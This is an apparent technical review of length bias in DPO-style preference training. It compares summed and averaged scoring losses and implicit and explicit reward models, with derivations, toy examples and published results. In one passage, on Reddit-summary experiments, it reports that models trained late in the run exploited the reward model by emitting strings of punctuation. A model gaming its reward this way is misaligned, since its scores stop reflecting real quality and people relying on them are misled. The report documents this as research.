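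On the dialogues, most of this happened early. Within the first tenth of a pass through the data, answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's. The win rate against the dataset's preferred replies, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same point. After that, only length and KL divergence from the reference kept rising.

In other experiments from 2024, DPO lengthened answers less consistently. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, trained several models on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 preference pairs, and measured the length of their answers on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended questions. The average answer grew from 262 to 372 tokens for Tulu 2 13B, but only from 421 to 422 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization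 in Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same Llama model, dataset and benchmark, and found that the average rose from 326 to 393. Their Qwen2 7B Instruct model gave longer answers on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO, but on another benchmark, MT-Bench, its average fell from 359 to 321. Lengthening is therefore common, but its size depends on the starting model, the training set-up and the prompts.

### Is it the data or the loss?

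The oldest explanation is that the labels favour long responses. If longer responses win more often, length helps predict the label. Any scorer trained on the labels can learn this, including an explicit reward model, and RLHF already had a verbosity problem before DPO existed.

However, in Park and colleagues' data, the preferred responses are only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogues and 8% longer in the summaries, so imitation can't account for answers that are twice as long. They attribute the rest to extrapolation. When they used the trained models to score the dataset's own responses, the scores had little or no correlation with length. When they used each model to score its own answers, length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in the scores. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the implicit reward goes wrong on responses unlike its training data. Some of the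 correlation could also come from the KL effect described above, which applies to any model scoring its own text, and their regression can't separate the two causes.

Liu and colleagues look for the cause in the loss itself. Write $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response under the model in training. Differentiating the DPO loss with respect to each gives

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial p_w}\right|\Big/\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial p_l}\right|=\frac{p_l}{p_w}$$

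A longer response usually has a much lower probability. If the preferred response is longer, the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the preferred response's is huge, and Liu and colleagues conclude that training concentrates on making the long response more likely. If the rejected response is longer, training concentrates on suppressing it, which doesn't necessarily make the short preferred response more likely. Over many pairs, the model would drift towards long answers.

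The formula is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which changes $p_w$ in proportion to $p_w$ itself. This cancels the $1/p_w$ in the loss's derivative, and the same happens for $p_l$, so a DPO update scales the changes to both log-probabilities by the same factor, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. If $p_w=10^{-60}$ and $p_l=10^{-30}$, the ratio of Liu and colleagues is $10^{30}$, yet raising $p_w$ by 1% lowers the loss as much as cutting $p_l$ by 1%. Liu and colleagues also find that the difference in raw log-probability moves with the difference in length. This is expected for raw sums, but DPO's score subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities.

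Lu and colleagues argue that when a preferred response is much longer than the rejected one, its reward is overestimated because it sums over more tokens, and the response contributes more to the gradient. In their view, a short preferred response gets an underestimated reward and a weaker gradient, even if it is better. DPO would then learn mostly from pairs in which the longer response was preferred.

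This is partly correct. The gradient of a longer response's log-probability sums more terms, and *TAB-PO* (2026), which trains models to produce structured records, reports the same concern that long outputs dominate training simply because they have more tokens. But the factor $\sigma(-m)$ works against this effect by giving less weight to pairs with inflated margins and more to pairs with understated ones. The over- and underestimates also depend on both responses having positive average log-ratios, as in the top row of the table.

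An experiment by Lu and colleagues makes a better case than the algebra. They drew two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter, and trained Tulu 2 13B on each. The starting model averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following. DPO raised this average to 51.0 with the first set but lowered it to 40.6 with the second. The labels alone can't explain the drop, because the average was 49.7 when Lu and colleagues trained on the same labels with their own loss, which compares equal numbers of tokens. The benchmarks measure accuracy, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the same mechanism makes answers longer.

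### Repairs that keep the sum

All three groups proposed a modified loss in 2024. Park and colleagues go back to the RLHF objective and subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this reward gives

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha(T_w-T_l)\big)$$

The plus sign gives a long preferred response a bonus, which lowers the pair's loss and so reduces how much the model learns from that pair. With $\alpha=0.01$ and a tied pair ($m=0$), the factor in the gradient is 0.5 for responses of equal length. It drops to 0.27 if the preferred response is 100 tokens longer and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. In effect, each pair gets a target margin of $\alpha(T_l-T_w)$.

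With the penalty, average lengths fell close to those of the starting model. Win rates at the same $\beta$ rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. But when answer lengths were similar, a penalised model with a small $\beta$ beat an unpenalised one with a large $\beta$ by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries. The penalised models' scores for their own answers still rose with length.

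LD-DPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, reduces the weight of the part of the longer response that extends beyond the shorter one. If $T_m$ is the length of the shorter response, the modified log-probability is

$$\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t\le T_m}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\lambda\sum_{t>T_m}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary DPO, and setting $\lambda=0$ cuts the longer response off at $T_m$. In the Canberra example, the correct answer scores 1.2 with four tokens. The first four tokens of the Sydney answer add up to 0.8 and the other six to 0.7. Discounting those six log-ratios changes the margin from −0.3 at $\lambda=1$ to 0.05 at $\lambda=0.5$ and 0.4 at $\lambda=0$.

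SamPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, instead picks $T_m$ tokens at random from the longer response and adds up only their log-ratios:

$$m=\beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\ell_t(y_w)-\beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\ell_t(y_l),\qquad |S_w|=|S_l|=\min(T_w,T_l)$$

For the Canberra pair, the margin is 0.9 if the four sampled tokens include "Sydney", which happens 40% of the time, and 0.4 if they don't. On average, the sampled sum equals the longer response's mean log-ratio times the length of the shorter response, so SamPO is close to dividing by length, with some added randomness.

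Two of the groups compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The length-controlled win rates below correct for the tendency of the judge, GPT-4, to favour long answers.

| Method | Tokens, Lu and colleagues | Win rate (%) | Tokens, Liu and colleagues | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 421 | 22.9 | 326 | 38.3 |
| DPO | 422 | 23.2 | 393 | 40.2 |
| Length penalty | 377 | 27.4 | 318 | 41.1 |
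| SamPO | 375 | 32.0 | 368 | 40.8 |
| LD-DPO | not tested | not tested | 308 | 44.0 |

Each repair shortens the answers and raises the win rate in both sets of tests, which is fairly good evidence that plain DPO partly optimizes for length. The ranking of the repairs is less certain, because each group's method came first in its own tests, and SamPO's lead over DPO was nearly 9 points in one set and less than 1 in the other. In a human evaluation by Lu and colleagues, annotators accepted 78% of a 72-billion-parameter model's answers after SamPO and 72% after DPO. Other researchers divide by length, and Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) do so by default in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*.

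### Some of the length is quality

People often prefer a longer answer because it contains more of what they need. A reward that rises with useful detail is therefore valid, and the ideal DPO model would represent it. But preference labels don't show whether someone chose a response for its detail or its length, and all three repairs work from token counts, which don't show this either.

Liu and colleagues found signs of this in their results. As they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5 on Llama 3 8B Instruct, answers became much shorter and scores improved. Below 0.5, answers hardly got any shorter, but scores declined. They conclude that the later part of a long response contains preferences worth learning. The best $\lambda$ was 0.3 for Llama 2 13B Chat, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B Instruct. They suggest that more capable models learn more from the extra text and so need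 less correction, but three models are too few to establish this trend.

On the Reddit summaries, SamPO actually produced longer outputs than DPO (70 tokens against 54) and had a higher win rate over the starting model (66% against 61%). GPT-4 judged the outputs without a correction for length, so some of that gain may come from a bias toward longer text.

In an extreme case, a strict length correction can discard the only text that distinguishes two answers. Suppose two answers to a medical question are identical, except that the preferred one ends with a sentence warning people with liver disease not to take the drug. In plain DPO, the shared text cancels and the margin is the sum of the log-ratios in the warning (leaving aside the token that ends each text). With LD-DPO at $\lambda=0$, the warning drops out and the margin is always zero, so the model learns nothing from the pair. Park's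 penalty keeps the warning in the score, but with $\alpha=0.01$ and a warning of 20 tokens it adds 0.2 inside the loss, which slightly weakens the training signal for the warning.

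## The case for averaging over tokens, and the case against

SamPO comes close to dividing a response's score by its length, and many researchers simply do the division. The averaged score is

$$\bar r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(y)$$

In the Canberra example, the correct answer has a summed score of 1.2 over four tokens, an average of 0.30. The Sydney answer has a summed score of 1.5 over ten tokens, an average of 0.15. Averaging changes the margin from −0.3 to +0.15, so the correct answer now scores higher, and the loss falls from 0.85 to 0.62.

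The ordinary tokens contribute −0.105 to the averaged margin, compared with −1.5 to the summed one, which is why the order changes. But averaging also reduces the effect of the mistake. The word "Sydney" lowers the sum by 0.3 but the average by only 0.03, and it would lower the average even less in a longer answer.

### A derivation of the averaged loss

The derivation of DPO produces a sum, so dividing by length needs an argument of its own. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, start from the fact that ordinary fine-tuning on example texts already averages its loss over tokens. They define an operator $F$ that turns a model into a new distribution over responses:

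$$F\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^{1/T}}{Z_F(x)}$$

The numerator is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If $\pi$ assigns every token a probability of 0.5, $F\pi$ assigns the same probability to a 10-token response and a 100-token response, although the 10-token response is far more probable under $\pi$.

Let $G$ stand for the usual RLHF step, which multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales them, where $R$ is the reward. Grinsztajn and colleagues apply $F$ to the reference model, then $G$, and then undo $F$, so that the new model is $\tilde\pi=F^{-1}GF\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Applying $F$ to both sides gives $F\tilde\pi=GF\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Taking logarithms and collecting the constants into one term then gives

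$$R(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{T}\log\frac{\tilde\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term cancels as it does in DPO, which leaves the averaged loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{T_w}\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\ell_t(y_w)-\frac{\beta}{T_l}\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\ell_t(y_l)\Big)$$

The argument requires a cap on response length. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, but the geometric mean of their token probabilities doesn't shrink to match, so $Z_F(x)$ is infinite without a cap. Developers cap the length anyway, so this is a minor restriction in practice.

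The resulting model depends on response length, although Grinsztajn and colleagues describe the optimisation as length-agnostic. Solving the equation above for the log-ratio gives $T\,(R/\beta-\log Z)$, which is proportional to length. The following example has three possible responses and $\beta=1$.

| Response | Tokens | Reward | Reference model | Ideal model, summed score | Ideal model, averaged score |
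|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and short | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Good and long | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Bad | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

With either score, both good responses outscore the bad one by exactly 1. The sum raises the probability of equally good responses by the same factor, while the average gives them the same log-ratio per token, so the longer one gains more in total. The averaged loss therefore has the same ideal model as ordinary RLHF with a reward of $T\,(R-\beta\log Z)$, which grows with length for any response whose reward $R$ is above the break-even point $\beta\log Z$.

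The example also shows that expressive power is no reason to prefer either score. For any reward on a finite set of responses, raising $Z(x)$ lowers every probability in the averaged solution, so exactly one value of $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Every reward therefore has a matching model under the average, as it does under the sum. The two scores differ in which model they match to a reward and in how training approaches that model.

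### An argument from annotators that like length

Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, a blog post prompted by SimPO, reaches an averaged loss by another route. Developers often have a language model label the preference pairs, and such annotators tend to favour long responses. Malladi cites earlier work in which the reward from some models grew linearly with length. She therefore writes the annotator's reward as length times a length-free reward, which is the one the developer wants:

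$$r_{\text{LM}}(x,y)=T\,r^\star(x,y),\qquad r^\star(x,y)=\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)}{T}$$

Putting the difference in $r^\star$ into the logistic function gives an averaged loss with no reference model. Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy and says she worked backwards from the answer. She also warns that there is no reason to believe $r^\star$ follows the Bradley-Terry model.

That last step is the weak one, because dividing the score by length doesn't correct a label that length has already biased. Suppose a 10-token answer has a length-free reward of 1 and a 30-token answer has 0.5. The annotator's rewards, $T\,r^\star$, are 10 and 15, so the annotator prefers the long answer, and the averaged loss trains the model to give the long answer the higher average. If the annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward $T\,r^\star$, the loss that fits them uses the difference in $T\,r^\star$,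 which by Malladi's definition is the difference between two summed log-probabilities. Read literally, her assumption therefore supports using the sum during training.

Malladi's derivation assumes that the annotator's reward is proportional to length and that the reward worth learning is not. Grinsztajn and colleagues assume nothing about how $R$ varies with length. Length enters their derivation only when they convert the distribution back into a language model.

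### Averaging changes the meaning of β

If both responses have $T$ tokens, an averaged loss with coefficient $\beta T$ is identical to a summed loss with coefficient $\beta$. Switching to the average without changing $\beta$ therefore weakens the regularisation by a factor of about the typical response length, and the model has to move its log-ratios that much further to reach the same margin. Comparisons between experiments have to account for this difference.

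Grinsztajn and colleagues did retune $\beta$, trying five values for each loss when they trained Llama 2 7B on the Reddit summaries. For DPO, the best value was 0.1 with the sum and 3 with the average. For IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error, the best value was 0.01 with the sum and 0.3 with the average. They write that the averaged versions do best at ten times the original $\beta$, but the values in their appendix differ by a factor of 30. That factor is close to the average length of a summary in this dataset, which Park and colleagues measured at 35 to 38 tokens.

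With a good $\beta$ for each loss, the one clear advantage of averaging was a higher reward at a given summary length. Grinsztajn and colleagues found this for both DPO and IPO by scoring 1,024 summaries at regular points in training and plotting reward against length. Rewards for the averaged versions rose more slowly at first, then passed those of the summed versions, and ended at a similar level.

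Two details limit this result. The same reward model that ranked the training pairs also scored the summaries, so the experiment measures how well each loss raises that model's scores, and the model matched only about 72% of the human labels in the validation set. The plot also leaves out the last quarter of training, when the models began to exploit the reward model with endless punctuation. Grinsztajn and colleagues found this reward hacking with every loss, but more with the averaged ones, whose summaries also grew longest. Among the final summaries they print, three of the four from averaged losses and one of the four from summed losses end in stray symbols or strings of punctuation, though the summed-loss example has by far the longest string. The extra probability that the averaged solution gives to long, high-reward text may contribute to this, but the experiment doesn't isolate a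 cause.

Grinsztajn and colleagues also guessed that an average would make the best $\beta$ depend less on the dataset, and later work gives this some support. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a $\beta$ of 0.005 with a sum and 2.0 with an average for chat responses of about 360 tokens. Between summaries and chat, the $\beta$ for the sum changes by a factor of 20, while the $\beta$ for the average stays nearly the same. Meng and colleagues mostly use 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, although they went up to 10 in a later set of runs.

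### SimPO depends on the average

SimPO averages the raw log-probabilities and has no reference model:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Meng and colleagues argue for this score on the grounds that it is close to the quantity that guides generation. Systems that compare complete candidates, as in beam search, often rank them by average log-probability. But in their own tests, Meng and colleagues either sampled answers token by token or took the most probable token at each step, and neither procedure averages over the response.

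Their other, stronger reason is that a raw sum falls with length, so training with a summed loss has to inflate the token probabilities of a longer preferred response to score it above a shorter one. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for a model trained with SimPO's loss without the division by length, 0.59 for DPO, whose reference model removes part of the effect, and 0.34 for SimPO.

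*RainbowPO* (2024) lists three differences between SimPO and DPO: SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, adds a target margin and uses no reference model. Comparing the two methods therefore can't show the effect of averaging alone. Meng and colleagues removed the average from SimPO and, in a later appendix, added it to DPO. They ran both tests on two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, training Mistral-Base on UltraFeedback and Mistral-Instruct on pairs of its own responses ranked by a reward model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in percent.

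| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with a sum | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with an average | 21.0 | 21.7 |

Without the average, SimPO loses 10 to 13 points and produces long, repetitive text. Its answers grew by 22 to 26% in three of four comparisons and shrank by 6% in the fourth. Some of the lost points could be due to $\beta$, since a value of 2 suits an average but is extremely strong for a sum over hundreds of tokens. CPO, an older method, provides a rough check. It uses summed log-probabilities without a reference model and adds ordinary training on the preferred response. Meng and colleagues tuned its $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. It scored 9.8 on Mistral-Base and 23.8 on Mistral-Instruct, well below SimPO, though it also lacks the target margin.

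Meng and colleagues also report that the model trained with a sum gives negative margins to pairs in which the preferred response is shorter. However, they measured those margins with the averaged score, which that model was not trained to optimise. A pair can have a good summed margin and a bad averaged one, the reverse of the Canberra example.

With a reference model, averaging no longer helps reliably. It raised DPO's win rate by 5.9 points on Mistral-Base and lowered it by 5.1 on Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. UltraFeedback has a strong length bias, while the preferred and rejected responses in the Mistral-Instruct data have similar lengths. When lengths are similar, averaging does little more than rescale $\beta$, so the 5-point drop on Mistral-Instruct may be due more to the choice of $\beta$ than to averaging.

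### Averaging in open training recipes

Tülu 3 is a family of openly released models whose developers chose an averaged DPO loss after a comparison reported in *Tulu 3* (2024). They trained an early version of the 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and took the mean score across benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, code, chat and safety.

| Loss | β | Passes through the data | Learning rate | Mean score |
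|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | | 55.7 |
| DPO with a sum | 0.1 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 55.2 |
| DPO with an average | 2 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 46.8 |
| DPO with an average | 5 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 53.4 |
| DPO with an average | 10 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 55.2 |
| DPO with an average | 15 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 55.7 |
| DPO with an average | 5 | 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.1 |
| DPO with an average | 5 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 57.3 |

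The developers conclude that only the averaged loss improved on the starting model. But they report one setting for the summed loss and six for the averaged loss, with results ranging from much worse than the summed loss to somewhat better. Reducing the number of training passes from three to one raised the averaged loss's score by 3.9 points, almost twice its final lead over the summed loss, and the table doesn't include a single-pass run with the summed loss.

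The four averaged runs with three passes and the same learning rate as the summed run allow a fairer comparison. Their scores rise with $\beta$ and level off between 10 and 15. Huang and colleagues measured average lengths of 269 and 235 tokens for the preferred and rejected responses in UltraFeedback, so a summed coefficient of 0.1 is about as strong as an averaged coefficient of 25. The summed run's score of 55.2 is what one would expect from an averaged run on that plateau. These results therefore give no sign that averaging itself helps at comparable regularisation.

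SimPO, which divides by length in the same way, scored 51.8 and 52.9, below the starting model. This need not contradict the results of Meng and colleagues, whose main comparison used chat benchmarks. After users complained of losses in mathematics and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues found that a high learning rate improved SimPO's chat scores but worsened those skills.

The final Tülu 3 recipe uses the average with $\beta=5$ and a single pass over the data, for both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter model. Some later methods don't average, including the main one from Huang and colleagues in 2026, which keeps the total weight of a response equal to its number of tokens. Users of a software library may also average without noticing. Grinsztajn and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's implementation of IPO averages over tokens, although the paper that introduced IPO doesn't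 discuss the choice and has no experiments on language models.

### Reward per token or reward in total

The method of Huang and colleagues weights each token by the attention it receives when the model judges the pair. These weights add up to one, so the score multiplies them by the response length to keep the scale of a sum. Without that multiplication, the score is a weighted average, which they tested on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Besides AlpacaEval, they used MT-Bench, which rates answers from 1 to 10, and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical questions.

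| Benchmark | Weighted sum | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate (%) | 60.77 | 62.00 |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate (%) | 58.29 | 55.69 |
| MT-Bench score | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard win rate (%) | 52.06 | 44.59 |

They raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2.0 for the average, a factor of 400. The preferred and rejected responses in the training data average 357 and 366 tokens, so this roughly preserves the strength of regularisation, and failing to rescale $\beta$ can't explain the drop. The tuning was still uneven, because they chose the coefficient for the sum from four candidates but report only one value for the average. The loss of 7.5 points on Arena-Hard is far larger than the variation of about 0.7 points either way across repeated evaluations of the main model, but they didn't repeat the training.

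Some of the drop may come from the judges' preference for long answers. On AlpacaEval, averaging lowers the raw win rate but raises the length-corrected one, which suggests that it produces shorter answers. Arena-Hard has no such correction, and Meng and colleagues suspect that it favours long answers. But this preference probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since an answer to a technical question can also be too short to be useful.

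Huang and colleagues speculate that the averaged loss favors reward per token at the expense of the response's total reward. In the example of the medical answers that differ only in a warning, suppose the shared text has 100 tokens with a mean log-ratio of 0.05, the warning has 20 tokens with a mean of 0.03, and $\beta=1$. When the sums are compared, the shared text cancels and the answer with the warning scores 0.6 higher. But its average is 5.6/120, or about 0.047, compared with 0.050 for the answer without the warning. The warning adds to the total but lowers the average because it scores lower per token than the rest of the text.

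Training can correct this order, but it does so partly by lowering the log-probabilities of text in the preferred response. In the averaged loss, each shared token has a weight of 1/120 in the preferred response and 1/100 in the rejected one, a difference of −1/600. The update therefore raises the log-probabilities of the warning and lowers those of the shared text. With a summed loss, the two weights are equal, so the loss does not directly push the shared text's log-probabilities up or down. If the rejected response were longer, averaging would raise the shared text's log-probabilities instead.

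Despite this objection, an averaged loss need not produce terse models. In the three-response example, the ideal model under the average favoured the longer of two equally good responses, because a response's probability depends on its log-ratio per token multiplied by its number of tokens. Averaging changes how a judgement about the whole response translates into token probabilities. If people prefer an answer because it contains more, a model trained with the average can fit that preference only by raising the log-ratio per token throughout that answer relative to the other, whereas one trained with the sum can fit it through the additional text alone.

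### The same division in online reinforcement learning

A similar choice arises when a model learns from responses that it writes during training. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team published in July 2025, compares the probability of a complete response under the current model with its probability under the slightly older model that wrote it, and takes the $T$-th root of the ratio:

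$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

The logarithm of $s$ is an average of token log-ratios, with the older model in place of the reference. The algorithm uses $s$ to limit how far one batch of responses can move the model. If every token's log-probability has risen by 0.005, the plain ratio is 1.6 for a response of 100 tokens and 148 for one of 1,000, but $s$ is 1.005 for both, so the same limit can work for all lengths. The reward still applies to the whole response, and GSPO doesn't divide it by length. But the root puts a factor of $1/T$ into the gradient, so each token of a long response has less weight than each token of a short one with the same reward.

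## The case for a separate model that scores the whole response

Dividing by length changes how the token log-ratios combine, but the score still depends on the probability the model assigns to each token of the response. An explicit reward model instead computes its score from the network's internal state at the end of the text. If a medical answer ends with a warning for people with liver disease, the warning changes that state and can raise the score by any amount, regardless of the warning's length.

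People who favour this design expect the network's final state to reflect what a text means. Two answers that make the same point should produce similar final states even if they share almost no tokens, while their token log-ratios need not be similar.

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open whether it would handle unfamiliar material as well as a method that learns an explicit reward. Their first results suggested that DPO models generalise about as well as models trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, but they said a more comprehensive study was needed.

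### How far implicit scorers fall behind

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two kinds of scorer directly. They trained each of three models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) on one of three preference datasets, then measured accuracy on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. The scorers were about equally accurate on the held-out pairs, where the explicit one did better in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit scorer did better in more than 90%, sometimes even when the implicit scorer had been more accurate on the held-out pairs. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit scorer lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at most.

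Datasets differ in prompts and responses, so the researchers also changed one at a time, using Gemma 2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same annotators had judged. To change the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts and had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit scorer was more accurate in both tests.

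A gap of 3% is modest, but any gap is odd because the two scorers can share the same starting network, training pairs and loss. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, attributes the gap partly to the implicit scorer having to both generate and score responses, but the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment counts against that explanation.

### What one update does to other responses

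Razin and colleagues look for the cause in how training on one pair changes the scores of other responses. To simplify the algebra, they freeze the network's internal states and train only the last layer. That layer is the vector $u$ in the explicit scorer and the output matrix in the implicit scorer. The output matrix has one row per vocabulary token and turns an internal state into next-token probabilities.

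Take a gradient step on a training pair $(y_w,y_l)$ with prompt $x$, and consider an unseen response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. The explicit score of the unseen response changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g=\sigma(r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w))$ is the usual factor that shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. The dot product measures similarity between internal states. The unseen response therefore gains if its final state is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Its wording matters only through its effect on that state.

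The implicit score changes by a sum that compares every position $k$ in the unseen response with every position $l$ in each training response:

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta g\beta^2\Big(\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y_w)\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y_{w,<l}}\big\rangle-\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y_l)\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y_{l,<l}}\big\rangle\Big)$$

Similarity between states appears here too, but a coefficient that depends on the exact tokens multiplies it. For a training response $y$, this coefficient is

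$$\rho_{k,l}(y)=\mathbb{1}[\bar y_k=y_l]-\pi(\bar y_k\mid x,y_{<l})-\pi(y_l\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\sum_v\pi(v\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi(v\mid x,y_{<l})$$

The first term is 1 if the two positions hold the same token and 0 otherwise, and the last sum runs over the vocabulary. If the tokens match, the coefficient is positive, and similarity to the preferred response raises the score, as it does in the explicit scorer. If they differ, the coefficient can be negative, in which case similarity lowers the score. A negative coefficient is most likely when each token would have been plausible in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

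Suppose a prompt asks for agreement or disagreement in one word. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and gives "no", "certainly" and "never" 0.2 each, and the training pair prefers "yes" to "no". All four words follow the same prompt, so the similarity is the same positive number for each, and any difference in their score changes comes from the coefficients. The last column of the table gives the change in score, in units of $\eta g\beta^2$ times that similarity.

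| Response | Coefficient with "yes" | Coefficient with "no" | Change in implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.48 | −0.32 | 0.80 |
| no | −0.32 | 0.88 | −1.20 |
| certainly | −0.32 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| never | −0.32 | −0.12 | −0.20 |

"Certainly" loses reward although it means the same as the preferred answer, "yes". Probabilities must add up to one, and "yes" gains more probability than "no" loses, so the difference comes from "certainly" and "never". "Never" loses exactly as much reward as "certainly", so the update hasn't taught the scorer which of the two is better. With an explicit scorer, the same training pair raises the score of "certainly" and lowers that of "never" if the state after "certainly" resembles the state after "yes" and the state after "never" resembles the state after "no".

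Real training also changes the internal states, which adds terms to both formulas. These terms depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret, so Razin and colleagues rely on experiments to show that the mechanism still operates when every parameter is trained.

### An exact result for one-token answers

Razin and colleagues' second theorem proves a stronger result under strict conditions. It assumes that the internal states are frozen, that every training response is one token long, and that both scorers can rank all the training pairs correctly. The learning rate must be small enough, and the reference model is the model before training. The test responses are also single tokens, none of which appears as a response in the training data.

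Gradient descent then brings both scorers to perfect accuracy on the training pairs. On the test pairs, the implicit scorer has an accuracy of exactly 0.5 at every point in training. The explicit scorer eventually ranks correctly at least every test pair that a particular vector $u^*$ ranks correctly, where $u^*$ is the shortest vector that separates every training pair by at least 1:

$$u^*=\arg\min_u\|u\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\big\langle u,\,h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle\ge1\ \text{for every training pair}$$

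The implicit scorer cannot rank two tokens it was not trained on. Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one cancels from the margin, and the loss depends only on the two tokens' rows in the output matrix. A token that never appears in the training responses keeps its initial row. If both tokens in a test pair are new, the margin is therefore zero, and the tie counts as half correct.

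The explicit scorer's guarantee holds only if the network's states after "certainly" and "never" are usefully related to those after "yes" and "no". Otherwise, $u^*$ also does no better than chance. Razin and colleagues also cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit scorers generalise well to new prompts as long as the responses are the ones used in training, so their weakness is specific to new wording in the responses.

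The theorem is narrow because it assumes one-token responses, but that assumption also rules out summing as the reason for the failure, since there is only one log-probability. The failure is also consistent with the representation theorem. An implicit scorer that ranks "certainly" above "never" exists, and one could build it by changing their rows in the output matrix, but gradient descent on the training pairs doesn't make that change.

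### Reworded answers, new subjects

In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues used 80 training prompts and 40 test prompts, each asking whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of scorer from four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, updating all parameters. They then tested the scorers on reworded answers such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

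| Answers | Prompts | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded | Training | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| Reworded | Test | 1.00 | 0.019 |

An implicit scorer that had learned nothing about the new wording would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.02 means that what it learned pushed it toward the wrong answers. The word "My" is probably the reason. Two of the four disagreeing answers in the training data begin with "My" and none of the agreeing ones do, so training lowers the probability of opening with "My". Both reworded agreeing answers open with that word. This fits the claim that implicit scorers depend on exact tokens, but it also means that the near-zero score depends heavily on the choice of phrases, and other phrases might have given a much higher score.

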